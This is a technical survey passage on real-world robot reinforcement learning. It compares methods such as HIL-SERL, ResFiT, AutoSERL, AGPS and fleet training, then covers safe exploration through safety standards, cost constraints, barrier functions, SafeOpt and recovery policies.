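In 2016, Levine and colleagues at Google reported that between 6 and 14 robot arms had practised picking objects out of bins for two months, making more than 800,000 grasp attempts. Two years later, Google researchers used a system called QT-Opt to train a Q-function on about 580,000 attempts. The resulting policy succeeded in 96% of its grasps on unfamiliar objects. Collecting those 580,000 attempts took seven robots several weeks, according to Ankile and colleagues.

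By 2022, training times for some skills were much shorter. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine trained a four-legged robot to walk in 20 minutes. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues took an hour to train one to roll off its back, stand up and walk, using a learned model that predicts the results of actions.

Some of the reduction in training time came from better algorithms and some from narrower tasks. The Google arms had to find and grasp many different objects from camera images, and they learned only at the end of each attempt whether the grasp had worked. A walking robot can earn a reward at every step for moving forward, and it has no objects to put back.

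HIL-SERL is similarly narrow because it trains a separate policy for each task. But it learns from camera images and a sparse reward, so its training times are more comparable with those of the grasping experiments.

### Using each step many times

PPO needs so many steps because it learns only from data that the latest policies have collected, and it soon discards that data. An off-policy method can store every step and learn from it repeatedly, even after the policy has changed. The stored data may also include human demonstrations or data from earlier experiments.

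HIL-SERL takes its half-and-half training batches from RLPD, a simple method of this kind that Ball, Smith and colleagues published in 2023. The fixed split between old data and new experience matters because the new experience soon outnumbers the demonstrations. Twenty demonstrations of the memory card task contain at most 2,000 steps, and an hour of continuous movement may add 36,000 more. With purely random sampling, the demonstrations would then make up about 5% of a batch, whereas RLPD keeps their share at 50%.

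Learning repeatedly from the same stored data can make the Q-function overrate actions missing from that data, as in offline RL. RLPD counters this with layer normalisation, which limits extreme estimates by keeping the signals inside the network within a steady range. Ankile and colleagues found layer normalisation crucial in their own method.

They also tested how many network updates to make per robot step. On the simulated box task, learning was noticeably slower with one update for every two steps. Four updates per step gave most of the benefit, and eight or more added little. They also let the reward spread backwards through the episode three steps at a time instead of one, which helps when the only reward comes at the end. With all these measures, they needed about 200 times fewer steps than PPO, but the extra computation meant their robot had to wait for the computer.

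Reusing data does not help much if the data contain few successes. SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, uses RLPD with demonstrations but without human corrections. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* describes tests of SERL on six tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each. After eight minutes of training, SERL inserted a USB plug in 20 of 50 trials. It never succeeded on four of the other five tasks, even after up to 45 minutes of training.

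### A person who steps in

HIL-SERL adds human corrections to this recipe. An engineer first chooses the cameras, crops their images to the area that matters and shrinks them to 128 by 128 pixels. A small vision network, pretrained on a large collection of photographs, turns the images into features, so the robot doesn't have to learn to see from scratch. A person then steers the robot to collect examples for the success classifier, and afterward to record 20 to 30 demonstrations.

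During practice, the person takes over when the robot gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from. This happens often at first and less as the policy improves. The program keeps one store for demonstrations and another for practice. Corrections go into both, while the policy's own actions go only into the practice store. Half of every batch comes from the demonstration store, which is much smaller, so training samples each correction far more often than each of the policy's own actions.

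Luo and colleagues found that the policy improves faster when the person makes short, specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this inflates the Q-function's estimates. Liu and colleagues later reduced this inflation.

Training all twelve tasks took just under 24 hours in total, including resets, planned stops and computation. By the end of training, the share of steps under human control fell to zero on the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plotted it.

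A person has to be present throughout HIL-SERL training, except on the fast whip and pan-flipping tasks, because nobody knows in advance when the robot will need help. The method greatly reduces robot time and elapsed time, but each hour of practice takes up to an hour of a person's attention. With one supervisor per robot, the number of people needed grows with the number of robots.

### Small corrections to an existing policy

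RL can start from a cloned policy that already succeeds some of the time, but updating the whole policy is difficult because modern cloned policies are large and often output many actions at once. Ankile and colleagues worked with a wheeled humanoid robot whose two arms and five-fingered hands take 29 commands at each step. A policy that outputs 30 steps of commands at once produces 870 numbers, too many for RL to search efficiently.

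Their method, ResFiT, therefore leaves the cloned policy unchanged and trains a small second network to correct it. At each step this network receives the camera images, the robot's joint readings and the action that the cloned policy proposes, and outputs a correction. The robot carries out the sum:

a = a_base + a_correction

The Q-function learns how well the combined action works. The search covers 29 numbers instead of 870, and engineers can limit the size of the corrections to keep the robot close to the demonstrated behaviour.

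In one task, the robot had to pick up a small woolly ball and put it in a box. The cloned policy succeeded 14% of the time, and after 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of movement, the corrected policy succeeded 64% of the time. In the other task, the robot passed a soft package from one hand to the other and put it down. Success rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts, or about 76 minutes of movement. To make the comparison fair, the researchers ran both policies from the same starting positions, in random order, and evaluators didn't know which was which.

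The short practice times don't include most of the human work. The cloned policies had learned from about 1,000 demonstrations for the ball task, spread over four objects, and about 900 for the package task. If each package demonstration took only as long as a practice attempt, the 900 would have taken more than three hours, not counting resets. A person also had to judge each practice attempt and reset the scene. Both policies still failed about a third of the time.

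ResFiT cannot find a completely different way of doing the task, because its corrections stay close to what the cloned policy does. Luo and colleagues had already seen a more severe version of this problem with an earlier correction method. Given 200 demonstrations, that method flipped an object in a pan 97% of the time but never inserted the memory card or fitted the dashboard panel. They blame the cloned policies, which were poor at precise work and gave RL a bad starting point.

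The same approach works with a VLA. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a method called RLT keeps the VLA fixed and trains a small correcting network on a single robot, with a sparse reward and human corrections. On a task of plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone, success rose from 60.0% to 75.8%. Average success over five tasks rose only from 81.0% to about 85%. RLT was a baseline for the study's own method, so the researchers had less reason to tune it.

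### Replacing the person

If human attention limits HIL-SERL, a program might replace the human supervisor. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* introduces AutoSERL, which does this with geometry and a single demonstration.

AutoSERL moves a window along the demonstrated path as the attempt proceeds. If the gripper is more than two centimetres from the nearest point in the window, the program steers it to within five millimetres of that point. It does this only if the point lies ahead, so this correction never pulls the robot back to where it has already been. If the robot makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the target, the program treats it as stuck, moves the arm back to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening permanently.

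All three parts mattered. Without the recovery step, AutoSERL did worse than SERL, because the window sometimes led the robot into positions where it got stuck. When the interventions never ended, performance on opening a drawer first rose and then fell, apparently because the policy came to rely on them.

The researchers measured how many minutes AutoSERL and HIL-SERL each took to reach 50 successes in 50 trials:

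| Task | AutoSERL (1 demonstration) | HIL-SERL (20 demonstrations and a supervisor) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

On these tasks, automatic guidance was about as good as a person for insertion and better for hanging things up. The tasks suited the method, though, because the robot already held the object, there was a single target, and every attempt began from the same position. HIL-SERL's original experiments varied the starting position, so these times are not comparable with those Luo and colleagues reported. A person still had to label the successes. On the power plug, AutoSERL coped with starting positions that varied by up to three centimetres, but there the researchers kept the interventions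 on throughout training.

A path from one demonstration is little help when something unexpected happens. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a large vision-language model as the supervisor. The model takes several seconds or more to answer, which is too slow to control the robot directly, so a faster program determines when to call it. This program compares camera images from the current attempt with those from the demonstrations, and pauses the robot if the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that about 95% of the demonstrations themselves would stay within it.

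The vision-language model then marks important points in the image, such as the USB socket, and a depth camera converts them into positions in space. From these, the model either plans a short corrective movement or draws a box around the part of the workspace that matters. If it draws a box, the robot can't leave it, so it wastes no time exploring elsewhere. The program also saves boxes that led to success for reuse, which halved the number of training steps on the USB task.

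The system, called AGPS, reached 100% success on inserting a USB plug after 8 minutes. It reached 100% on hanging a decorative knot from a hook after 50 minutes, while HIL-SERL had no success on that task until minute 42. But Chen and colleagues based each success rate on only ten trials, and ten successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

The vision-language model was much worse at the tasks than the policies it helped to train. On its own, it never inserted the USB plug, because it couldn't locate the socket precisely enough, but it hung up the knot in 90% of trials and folded a towel in 70%. A supervisor therefore doesn't need to be able to do the task, as long as it can bring the robot close enough to learn the rest through practice.

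AGPS eliminates human corrections, but people still had to record demonstrations, collect examples for the success classifiers and reset scenes by hand, particularly for the towel. The vision-language model also ran on a server with eight high-end graphics processors, so computing costs offset part of the saving in labour.

### Many robots, one policy

One robot produces only one stream of experience, but a fleet can practise in parallel. The robots send their data to a central computer, which sends back an improved policy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning while Deploying* with 16 two-armed AgiBot robots. They trained one policy to do eight tasks. Four involved restocking shops, and the other four took three to five minutes each: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

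Training began with offline RL on stored demonstrations, earlier attempts and recordings in which people deliberately explored failures. The robots then practised for four hours, with people taking over when necessary, and produced about 60 robot-hours of data. A value function learned from everything the robots did, including their failures. To keep updates fast during practice, the program changed only the part of the VLA that generates actions, not the part that interprets images and language.

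The average score rose from 0.76 for imitation to 0.88 after offline RL and 0.95 after the four hours of practice. So more than half the improvement came before the fleet started practising, from data that people and robots had already spent time collecting. A version of DAgger with the same four hours of practice scored 0.85.

For the long tasks, evaluators gave each sub-step 1, 0.5 or 0 points, so the policy's average of 0.91 is not a success rate. A robot that independently completes each of six sub-steps 91% of the time would finish the whole task without an error only 57% of the time.

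The 96-robot experiment used six times as many robots on a single task, packing a phone and its accessories into a box. It ran from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour's break for lunch. The robots made 9,834 attempts over 660 robot-hours. A single robot working the same hours each day would have needed more than three months.

At this scale, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, ranging from a computer running out of memory to a failed sensor. The software restarted the affected robots while the others carried on. The researchers estimated that if every policy update had waited for one more attempt from each robot, the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts, mostly because some attempts and resets take much longer than others.

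The size of the fleet had a large effect. Each robot practised for the same amount of time, so a larger fleet also meant more data:

| Robots | Success rate on phone packaging |
|---|---|
| Before fleet practice | 79.2% |
| 8 | below 79.2% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

With few robots, practice made the policy worse. The researchers suggest that a small fleet doesn't collect enough varied successes to cover the ways the policy fails. The method copies only successful attempts, so it cannot correct a failure unless some robot has got past the point where it happens.

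For the same reason, the method must be selective about what it copies. When the researchers trained the 16-robot version on all successes equally, instead of favouring moments that resembled the run-up to a failure, the success rate was 64.2%, well below the starting point. Ankile and colleagues also tried copying a policy's own successes, in simulation, and saw little improvement. Their explanation is that the remaining failures were mostly due to imprecision, and that precision is hard to improve without a value function.

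The fleet also started from a policy that had already taken a lot of human time to train. Imitation alone averaged 36.3% success over the study's five tasks. Human corrections, collected on many robots at once, raised the average to 81.0%, and fleet practice without corrections then raised it to 97.3%. The correction stage, which needed expert operators, produced almost three times as large a gain as the fleet practice, although the last few points are often the hardest to get.

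Even then, people had to label and reset every attempt. If that took half a minute each time, 9,834 attempts would require about 82 hours of work. Labeling and resetting take less skill than steering a robot, but the work grows in proportion to the number of robots.

### What each method spends

| Method and task | Robot time in practice | Elapsed time in practice | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
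| HIL-SERL, memory card | up to 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 20 demonstrations, classifier examples, a supervisor throughout |
| ResFiT, passing a package | 76 minutes of movement | longer, with resets and computation | about 900 demonstrations, a label and a reset for each attempt |
| AutoSERL, hanging a spoon | up to 35 minutes | 35 minutes | 1 demonstration, a label for each attempt |
| AGPS, hanging a knot | up to 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 20 demonstrations, classifier examples, resets |
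| 16-robot fleet, eight tasks | about 60 hours | 4 hours | demonstrations and other recordings, interventions |
| 96-robot fleet, phone packaging | 660 hours | just under 8 hours | demonstrations and corrections beforehand, then 9,834 labels and resets |

The tasks differ too much to rank the methods, but the table shows where each saving comes from. ResFiT needs little practice because people recorded hundreds of demonstrations first. AutoSERL and AGPS reduce supervision on short tasks with a simple layout. Fleets reduce elapsed time but not total robot time, which they may increase substantially.

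Robot time would cost almost nothing if the robots did useful work while they learned. AGIBOT Finch's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the 16-robot study, describes this as the long-term aim, with data coming from robots at work in homes, shops and factories. Customers would then have to tolerate the failures that the robots learn from, and someone would still have to determine which attempts had failed.

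Fleets also make testing faster. Phone packaging takes about four minutes per attempt, so 3,000 test attempts would take one robot about 205 hours. The 96 robots achieved 24 attempts a minute, and at that rate they could finish in just over two hours. This would measure the fleet's average reliability, though, and a robot with a worn gripper or a badly aligned camera could still fail far more often than the others.

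## Exploration that can break the robot or hurt people

Exploration is unsafe when trying a new action during practice can damage the robot or an object, or injure a person.

A finished policy can also be unsafe. For example, a fully trained HIL-SERL policy pushed a vent lid right through its opening in 16% of test trials. Engineers can catch such a policy by testing it before deployment, but they cannot test exploration in the same way because the policy keeps changing and the robot is supposed to try new things. A mechanical fault, such as a failed sensor or a loose screw, can cause an accident whether or not the robot is learning. Learning often brings on these faults sooner, because the robot's unusual movements strain its parts.

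### Why safe learning depends on prior knowledge

A robot that must never cause damage can try only actions that prior knowledge already shows to be safe. Suppose a robot arm has never pressed on a certain plastic cover with more than 10 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a litre of water. Its data are equally consistent with the cover surviving 30 N and with it cracking. The arm can find out by pressing harder, which may crack the cover, or it can rely on prior knowledge, such as the manufacturer's rating, a simulation, or an engineer's experience with similar plastics.

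*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point formally: without assumptions about how the robot and its surroundings behave, nobody can certify any policy as safe. This includes a policy of doing nothing, which could make a robot fall if it is halfway through a step.

One objection is that harm often comes with a warning. A person pushing in a tight plug feels the resistance rise and eases off before anything breaks. A robot with a force sensor could do the same and learn from near misses.

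This works if the force cannot rise too suddenly. Let F(x) be the force when the gripper has pushed x millimetres past first contact, and suppose that each further millimetre adds at most L newtons:

F(x′) ≤ F(x) + L |x′ − x|

If the sensor reads 20 N, the cover can take 50 N and L is 10 N per millimetre, the robot can safely push another 3 mm, then measure again before deciding whether to continue. But the robot has not learned L or the 50 N limit from practice. If the material is stiffer than the engineer assumed and L is 40 N per millimetre, the same 3 mm push could raise the force to 140 N. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant, and many proofs of safe learning assume that the designer knows it.

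The warning must also come early enough to limit the force. If the gripper moves at 10 cm/s into a surface whose resistance grows by 10 N per millimetre, the force rises by 1,000 N per second. A controller that reacts within 20 milliseconds lets it rise by 20 N, while a policy that acts ten times a second may let it rise by 100 N.

Some harms give no usable warning. A mug slides across a table with the same resistance right up to the edge. A walking robot tilts before it falls, but beyond a certain angle no movement can prevent the fall. Near misses therefore reduce the prior knowledge a robot needs, but somebody still has to know which reading to watch, how fast it can change and what value is too high.

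### Damage on real robots

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes damage in unusual detail. The four-legged robot weighs 1.2 kg, costs about $2,200 in parts and learns to walk in roughly an hour of practice. The team designed it to survive exploration, with oversized motors and legs that cannot hit each other.

The robot still wore holes in its feet while it learned, and the team had to fit them with flexible plastic "socks". Its feet also ground fine dust from the wooden floor, which changed the friction. Such wear makes earlier knowledge out of date, because a movement that was safe on a clean floor with intact feet may not be safe a few hours later.

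In one learning trial a leg broke. The team replaced it within ten minutes and carried on, but they also found that a screw was missing, which may have put extra load on the part. Other damage had nothing to do with learning:

| Damage | Circumstances | Did it arise during learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Holes in the Open Ant's feet | repeated impacts with the floor | yes |
| Broken Open Ant leg | a learning trial, with a screw missing | yes, though the missing screw may have contributed |
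| Damaged Open Ant leg shell | someone overloaded the leg by hand | no |
| Overheated motor on a cheaper version of the Open Ant | engineers stalled the joints under a heavy load for a stress test | no |
| Collisions between a model race car and tyres | Vignola and colleagues' comparison method, practising on the track | yes |
| Vent lid pushed through its opening | tests of a finished HIL-SERL policy | no |

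Heavier robots risk more damage. Humanoid says collisions and large forces are routine on its robots. It warns that an arm can overload its own structure when a joint reaches the end of its travel, but it does not say how many parts have broken.

None of the cases in the table involves a person. They come from research papers, not accident records, so they can't be used to estimate how often practising robots hurt people. There are certainly opportunities for injury, though. In the 96-robot phone-packaging experiment, people reset the scene for 9,834 attempts in one day, and Humanoid's bottle-picking robot hands each item to a person.

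### What safety standards require near people

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the task program. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards in September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them can now presume that its machine meets the legal safety requirements they cover.

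The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot", because an arm that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when it holds a blade. Only an application can count as collaborative, and Part 2 describes three ways to protect the people in it:

- In hand-guided control, a person leads the robot by hand, using a device that lets it move only while the person holds the switch in the right position.
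- In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how close people are, and the robot keeps a protective distance from them by slowing down or stopping.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only with forces and pressures too low to injure them.

The contact limits are different for a body part that the robot clamps and one that it pushes away, since a trapped hand cannot escape. Force and pressure also have separate limits, because a sharp edge concentrates force that a padded arm would spread over a large area.

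The limits have a medical basis. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), describes research with the University of Mainz that used a small plunger to map the human body's pain thresholds.

The 2025 revision also introduces a class of very weak robots. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) lists the conditions for Class I: the moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, the tool moves no faster than 250 mm/s, and the arm exerts at most 50 N. The robot must meet these conditions through its physical construction, not through software limits. A force of 50 N over an area of 0.5 cm² gives a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is below the pain threshold. On a sharp edge with an area of 1 mm², the same force would give 5,000 N/cm², so even a Class I robot needs a risk assessment for what it holds.

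All other industrial robots belong to Class II and need more dependable safety functions. These include an emergency stop, a protective stop that sensors can trigger, and a reduced-speed function that limits speed to 250 mm/s. The standard rates each function by performance level. For the robot's own safety functions, one way to reach the usual level, d, is to keep the rate of dangerous failures below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one every 2.3 million hours.

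A learning robot complicates the risk assessment because its program changes with every update. An engineer can deal with this by placing the limits in safety functions that the policy cannot alter. The assessment then has to cover every movement those limits permit, instead of one planned path.

ISO 10218 does not cover homes or most shops. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. Part 2 excludes any application to which the public or non-working adults have access (ISO, 2025). Companies that want robots to learn on the job in such places therefore cannot rely on ISO 10218 to show that the robots are safe.

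### Limiting the expected cost

The usual mathematical treatment of safe learning adds a second score. Besides the reward r, the robot incurs a cost c at each step, which might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The expected cost of a policy has the same form as its expected return:

J_c(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ]

The designer then chooses a limit d and looks for the policy that solves

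maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

In a constrained Markov decision process, the policy maximizes reward while keeping collisions within a set limit. Once the policy reaches that limit, a faster insertion cannot make up for an extra collision, as it could if each collision only subtracted a penalty from the reward. Penalties can also give the policy new ways to exploit the reward.

Many algorithms for this problem satisfy the constraint only at the end of training. A common one, the primal-dual method, multiplies the cost by a weight and raises the weight whenever the cost exceeds d. The robot therefore exceeds the limit before it learns to stay within it. Safe exploration is stricter because it requires every policy the robot runs during training to satisfy J_c(π) ≤ d.

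Even this stricter version can allow a lot of damage. Suppose the cost counts damaging events, without a discount, and d is 0.01 per episode. A robot that runs 240 episodes an hour completes 2,400 in ten hours, and can cause an average of 24 damaging events without breaking the constraint. This could be acceptable for a part that costs a few cents, but not for a wrist joint or a hand.

A lower limit on the probability of damage per episode is harder to check. To expect no more than one damaging event in 2,400 episodes of practice, the designer needs a limit of about 0.0004. Showing with 95% confidence that a single fixed policy meets this limit would take about 7,200 consecutive episodes without damage, three times as many as the practice itself.

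Discounting can also give late accidents too little weight. With γ = 0.97, a collision at step 80 adds only 0.09 to the cost, although it does as much damage as a collision at the start. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a discounted cost in its theory, whereas Vignola and colleagues sum the undiscounted costs of a fixed-length episode. For physical damage, the undiscounted sum usually makes more sense.

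### Limits at every step

A designer who cannot accept an average may instead require that

c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ c_max for every step t

This rules out offsetting one bad episode with many good ones. Sensors and physics are never fully predictable, so a practical version requires the condition to hold with high probability, which is hard to achieve over many steps. With 100 steps per episode, 2,400 episodes contain 240,000 steps. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation during practice is still 21%.

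Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeExplorer* that nobody can guarantee such a limit during training without prior knowledge of the robot's dynamics. They aim instead for as few violations as possible. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues offer guarantees for the expected cost, but leave limits on individual states to future work.

### Soft arms and force reflexes

The most common protection is compliance, which does not involve any learning. A compliant arm behaves like a spring, so when it meets an obstacle it yields instead of forcing its way to the commanded position. In the simplest model, the contact force is the stiffness of the spring times the distance between the arm's actual and commanded positions. With a stiffness of 1,000 N per metre, a command 2 cm inside a table produces 20 N. With 5,000 N per metre, it produces 100 N. If the controller also limits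 how far ahead of the arm the commanded position can be, it limits the steady force too, whatever the policy does. An impact at speed can briefly exceed this limit.

Humanoid found that a yielding joint protects the robot only until it reaches the end of its travel, after which the force passes directly into the robot's structure. A stiffer arm stays within its range more easily but absorbs less of each impact, and engineers would have to tune the stiffness for every task.

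The company therefore added a reflex, a program that monitors the force and torque at the wrist and stops the movement as soon as they pass a threshold. The program then plays the most recent commands in reverse, which quickly pulls the arm back the way it came.

The reflex also ends the episode, which teaches the policy to avoid triggering it. Humanoid gives a reward for success, and the policy can't earn it if the reflex ends the episode first. Over a training run, the reflex fired less and less often.

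Ending the episode after a hard collision would encourage collisions if the reward penalized every step. RECAP subtracts 1 point for each step, so a robot with 200 steps left would avoid losing 200 points by hitting something hard enough to end the episode. RECAP avoids this with a large penalty for failure.

The reflex responds to contact, so it cannot prevent the first impact. A wrist sensor may also miss a collision at the elbow, and pulling back is safe only if nobody has moved into the space the arm just left. Still, the reflex requires very little prior knowledge, just a force threshold and the assumption that the way back is clear.

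### Filtering actions with a barrier function

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes an action before it can do harm. One widely used kind relies on a barrier function, h(s), which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For an arm near a fixed obstacle, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus a safety margin.

The filter requires that h never shrink too fast for its current size:

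dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a rate that the engineer chooses. If the arm approaches at speed v, the clearance shrinks at that speed, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second and 5 cm of clearance, the filter caps the approach at 10 cm/s. At 1 cm it allows only 2 cm/s. Even if the policy always pushes towards the obstacle as fast as it can, the clearance follows

h(t) = h₀ e^(−αt)

It falls from 5 cm to 0.7 cm in the first second but never reaches zero.

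The filter changes the policy's action as little as possible. If the policy commands 25 cm/s towards the obstacle and 5 cm/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the obstacle to 10 cm/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The robot can explore freely as long as it satisfies the condition.

In theory this guarantee holds at every moment, not just on average, but it depends on accurate clearance measurements and on motors that follow the filter's commands. If the camera overestimates the distance by 1 cm, the arm can hit the obstacle while the measured clearance is still positive, unless the safety margin covers the error.

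Moving obstacles are harder. Suppose a person's hand comes towards the arm at 50 cm/s when the clearance is 5 cm. To keep the clearance from shrinking faster than 10 cm/s, the arm would have to retreat at 40 cm/s. An arm limited to 25 cm/s has no permitted action left, so the filter should have slowed it down or moved it away earlier. To do that, the filter has to predict how people move.

Contact tasks need a different barrier. A robot that has to press a memory card into its slot cannot keep its distance from the motherboard, so the engineer might put a barrier around the surrounding components and limit the force on the slot.

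### Cautious search from a safe starting point

A barrier function requires a model of the danger in advance. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, learns which settings are safe without trying dangerous ones. It starts from at least one setting the engineer knows is safe and expands outwards.

The method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested setting and gives an error range for the prediction. The range is narrow near settings that the robot has tested and wide far from them. If μ(x) is the predicted safety score of a setting x and σ(x) its uncertainty, SafeOpt tests x only if even the low end of the range is acceptable:

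μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ safety threshold

The number β sets how cautious the search is. If the score must stay above 0, SafeOpt may test a setting with a range of 0.4 to 1.0, but it cannot yet test one with a range of −0.4 to 1.4, even though that setting might be the best. Each test narrows the ranges of nearby settings, so the region the robot may explore gradually grows. SafeOpt divides its tests between settings that could be the best and settings that could extend this region.

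In 2016 Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used SafeOpt to tune the flight controller of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. They started with a controller that flew safely but poorly, and SafeOpt improved it automatically, using only settings it predicted to be safe.

The guarantee depends on the Gaussian process describing the real system well, including how abruptly its behaviour can change. This is a statistical form of the Lipschitz assumption. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have succeeded in the real world but point out that they handle only a few parameters. The methods therefore suit a controller with a handful of adjustable numbers, but not a neural network that turns camera images into movements.

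### Recovery policies

The learning policy controls the robot inside a safe region, and a recovery policy takes over whenever the robot leaves it. The recovery policy can be a hand-written controller or a network that has learned to stand the robot upright.

Designers differ in how they trigger the switch. Daneshmand and colleagues describe earlier methods that learn to predict the risk of a violation and switch when that risk passes a threshold, or that abort when the robot seems unlikely to be able to return. Their own system, SafeExplorer, uses a fixed measure of how far a legged robot is from standing normally. The permitted distance starts small and grows during training.

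These takeovers can distort training. PPO, the algorithm that SafeExplorer builds on, assumes that the current policy chose every action in the data. If the robot stumbles, recovers and then earns a high return, ordinary PPO also credits the learning policy for movements that the recovery policy made. A common statistical correction compares how probable each action is under the two policies, but it fails if the recovery policy always chooses the same action in a given state, because then there is no probability distribution to compare with.

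SafeExplorer leaves the recovery steps out of that comparison entirely. Its update follows

∇J_mix = E[ ( Σ 1[sₜ is in the safe region] ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) × return ]

The symbol ∇ means the direction in which to change the network's weights, and the bracketed 1 equals one inside the safe region and zero outside. The recovery policy does not depend on those weights, so its actions add no terms to the sum, but their effect on the return still counts. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this formula gives, on average, the correct direction for improving the combined behaviour of both policies.

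In simulation, the method produced fewer falls during training than ordinary PPO, by a factor of 255 on the two-legged HalfCheetah benchmark, 43 on a simulated Ant similar to the one that inspired Lupu and colleagues' robot, and 21 on a model of the four-legged Unitree Go1. Final performance matched or exceeded PPO's.

The Ant result is the most informative because the recovery policy was unreliable there. It failed to prevent a fall in 8.7% of its interventions, yet SafeExplorer reached the target performance in all ten training runs. None of the five main comparison methods reached it in any run.

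SafeExplorer has no results on hardware, and Daneshmand and colleagues do not present it as ready for training from scratch on a physical robot. It uses as much practice as typical training in simulation. The fall counts also apply only when a recovery controller already exists. A robot that had to learn recovery on its own hardware would fall many times before it had that protection.

### Exploring from a cautious policy

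Wendl and colleagues combine a backup policy with a guarantee on the expected cost. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. The robot tries to improve on this policy and returns to it whenever the risk becomes too high.

To estimate risk, SOOPER trains several neural networks to predict what the robot's actions will do. Where they disagree, the robot lacks experience, and the program adds a penalty to the predicted cost. Before each action it checks whether

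cost so far + γᵗ × (predicted cost of this action, then the cautious policy + uncertainty penalty) < d

Suppose, ignoring the discount, that the limit is 1, the robot has incurred a cost of 0.3, and the program predicts a further 0.4. If the uncertainty penalty is 0.2, the total is 0.9 and the robot carries out the new action. If the penalty is 0.4, the total is 1.1 and the cautious policy takes over. The penalty shrinks with more experience, so the robot can try an action it had to avoid before.

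The new policy trains on attempts predicted by the learned model. An attempt ends when the check would hand control to the cautious policy, and is scored with a low estimate of what that policy would have achieved from there. The new policy can therefore do better only by finding actions that pass the check and outperform the cautious policy. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to gather data that allow more actions to pass the check.

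Wendl and colleagues prove that with high probability the expected cost stays below d in every training episode. They also prove that average performance over all of training approaches that of the best safe policy. Their assumptions include known limits on how abruptly the dynamics can change, predictions whose error ranges contain the truth, and a starting policy that is safe under every model consistent with the initial knowledge.

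The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second and had to cope with delays in the motors and position measurements. The cautious policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled its reward while keeping the measured cost within the limit.

Vignola and colleagues use the same kind of car but handle uncertainty differently. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a set of M possible models of the car and accepts a policy only if it is safe in all of them:

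J_c(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for every model fₘ, m = 1, …, M

The margin Δ allows for the difference between the real car and the closest model in the set. For a given model accuracy, the required margin grows with the square of the episode's length. SBSRL also requires the robot to visit states where its predictions are uncertain, and stops exploration when no safe policy would yield enough new information.

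The theory requires enough models that at least one is close to the truth. Vignola and colleagues' lower bound on M, the number of models, grows exponentially with the number of quantities describing the robot's state. With mild illustrative values for the other terms (B = 1, φ = 1 and a 5% chance of failure), the bound is about 1,200 models for four quantities. For 45 quantities, the number of values in the car's observations, it is about 6 × 10²⁹.

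No computer could use that many, but Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice, and they used a small set of neural networks on the car. The proof therefore shows why the method is reasonable, but the evidence that it kept the real car safe comes from the experiment. Starting from recorded drives, SBSRL improved the car's reward over three training runs and stayed within the limit on collision energy. A version that checked only the average prediction hit the tyres harder or more often during training.

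Both tests used a small car among tyres, where a mistake does little damage. An industrial safety function must fail less than once in two million hours, and a handful of successful training runs cannot show that a method is that reliable. These methods are best seen as a way to reduce accidents on a robot that relies on an independent stop function for safety.

### A person as the safeguard

In HIL-SERL, the prior knowledge comes from a person who watches the robot. This person speeds up learning and can also stop a movement that is about to cause damage, even if nobody anticipated the danger, so no cost function or list of forbidden states is needed.

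Safety is only one reason to intervene. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* identifies three situations in which HIL-SERL needs a person: the arm oscillates around one spot, a wrong value estimate keeps driving it away from the target, or it is about to hit or get stuck on an obstacle. A supervisor who spends most of the time correcting oscillation and wrong value estimates may be slow to notice an obstacle.

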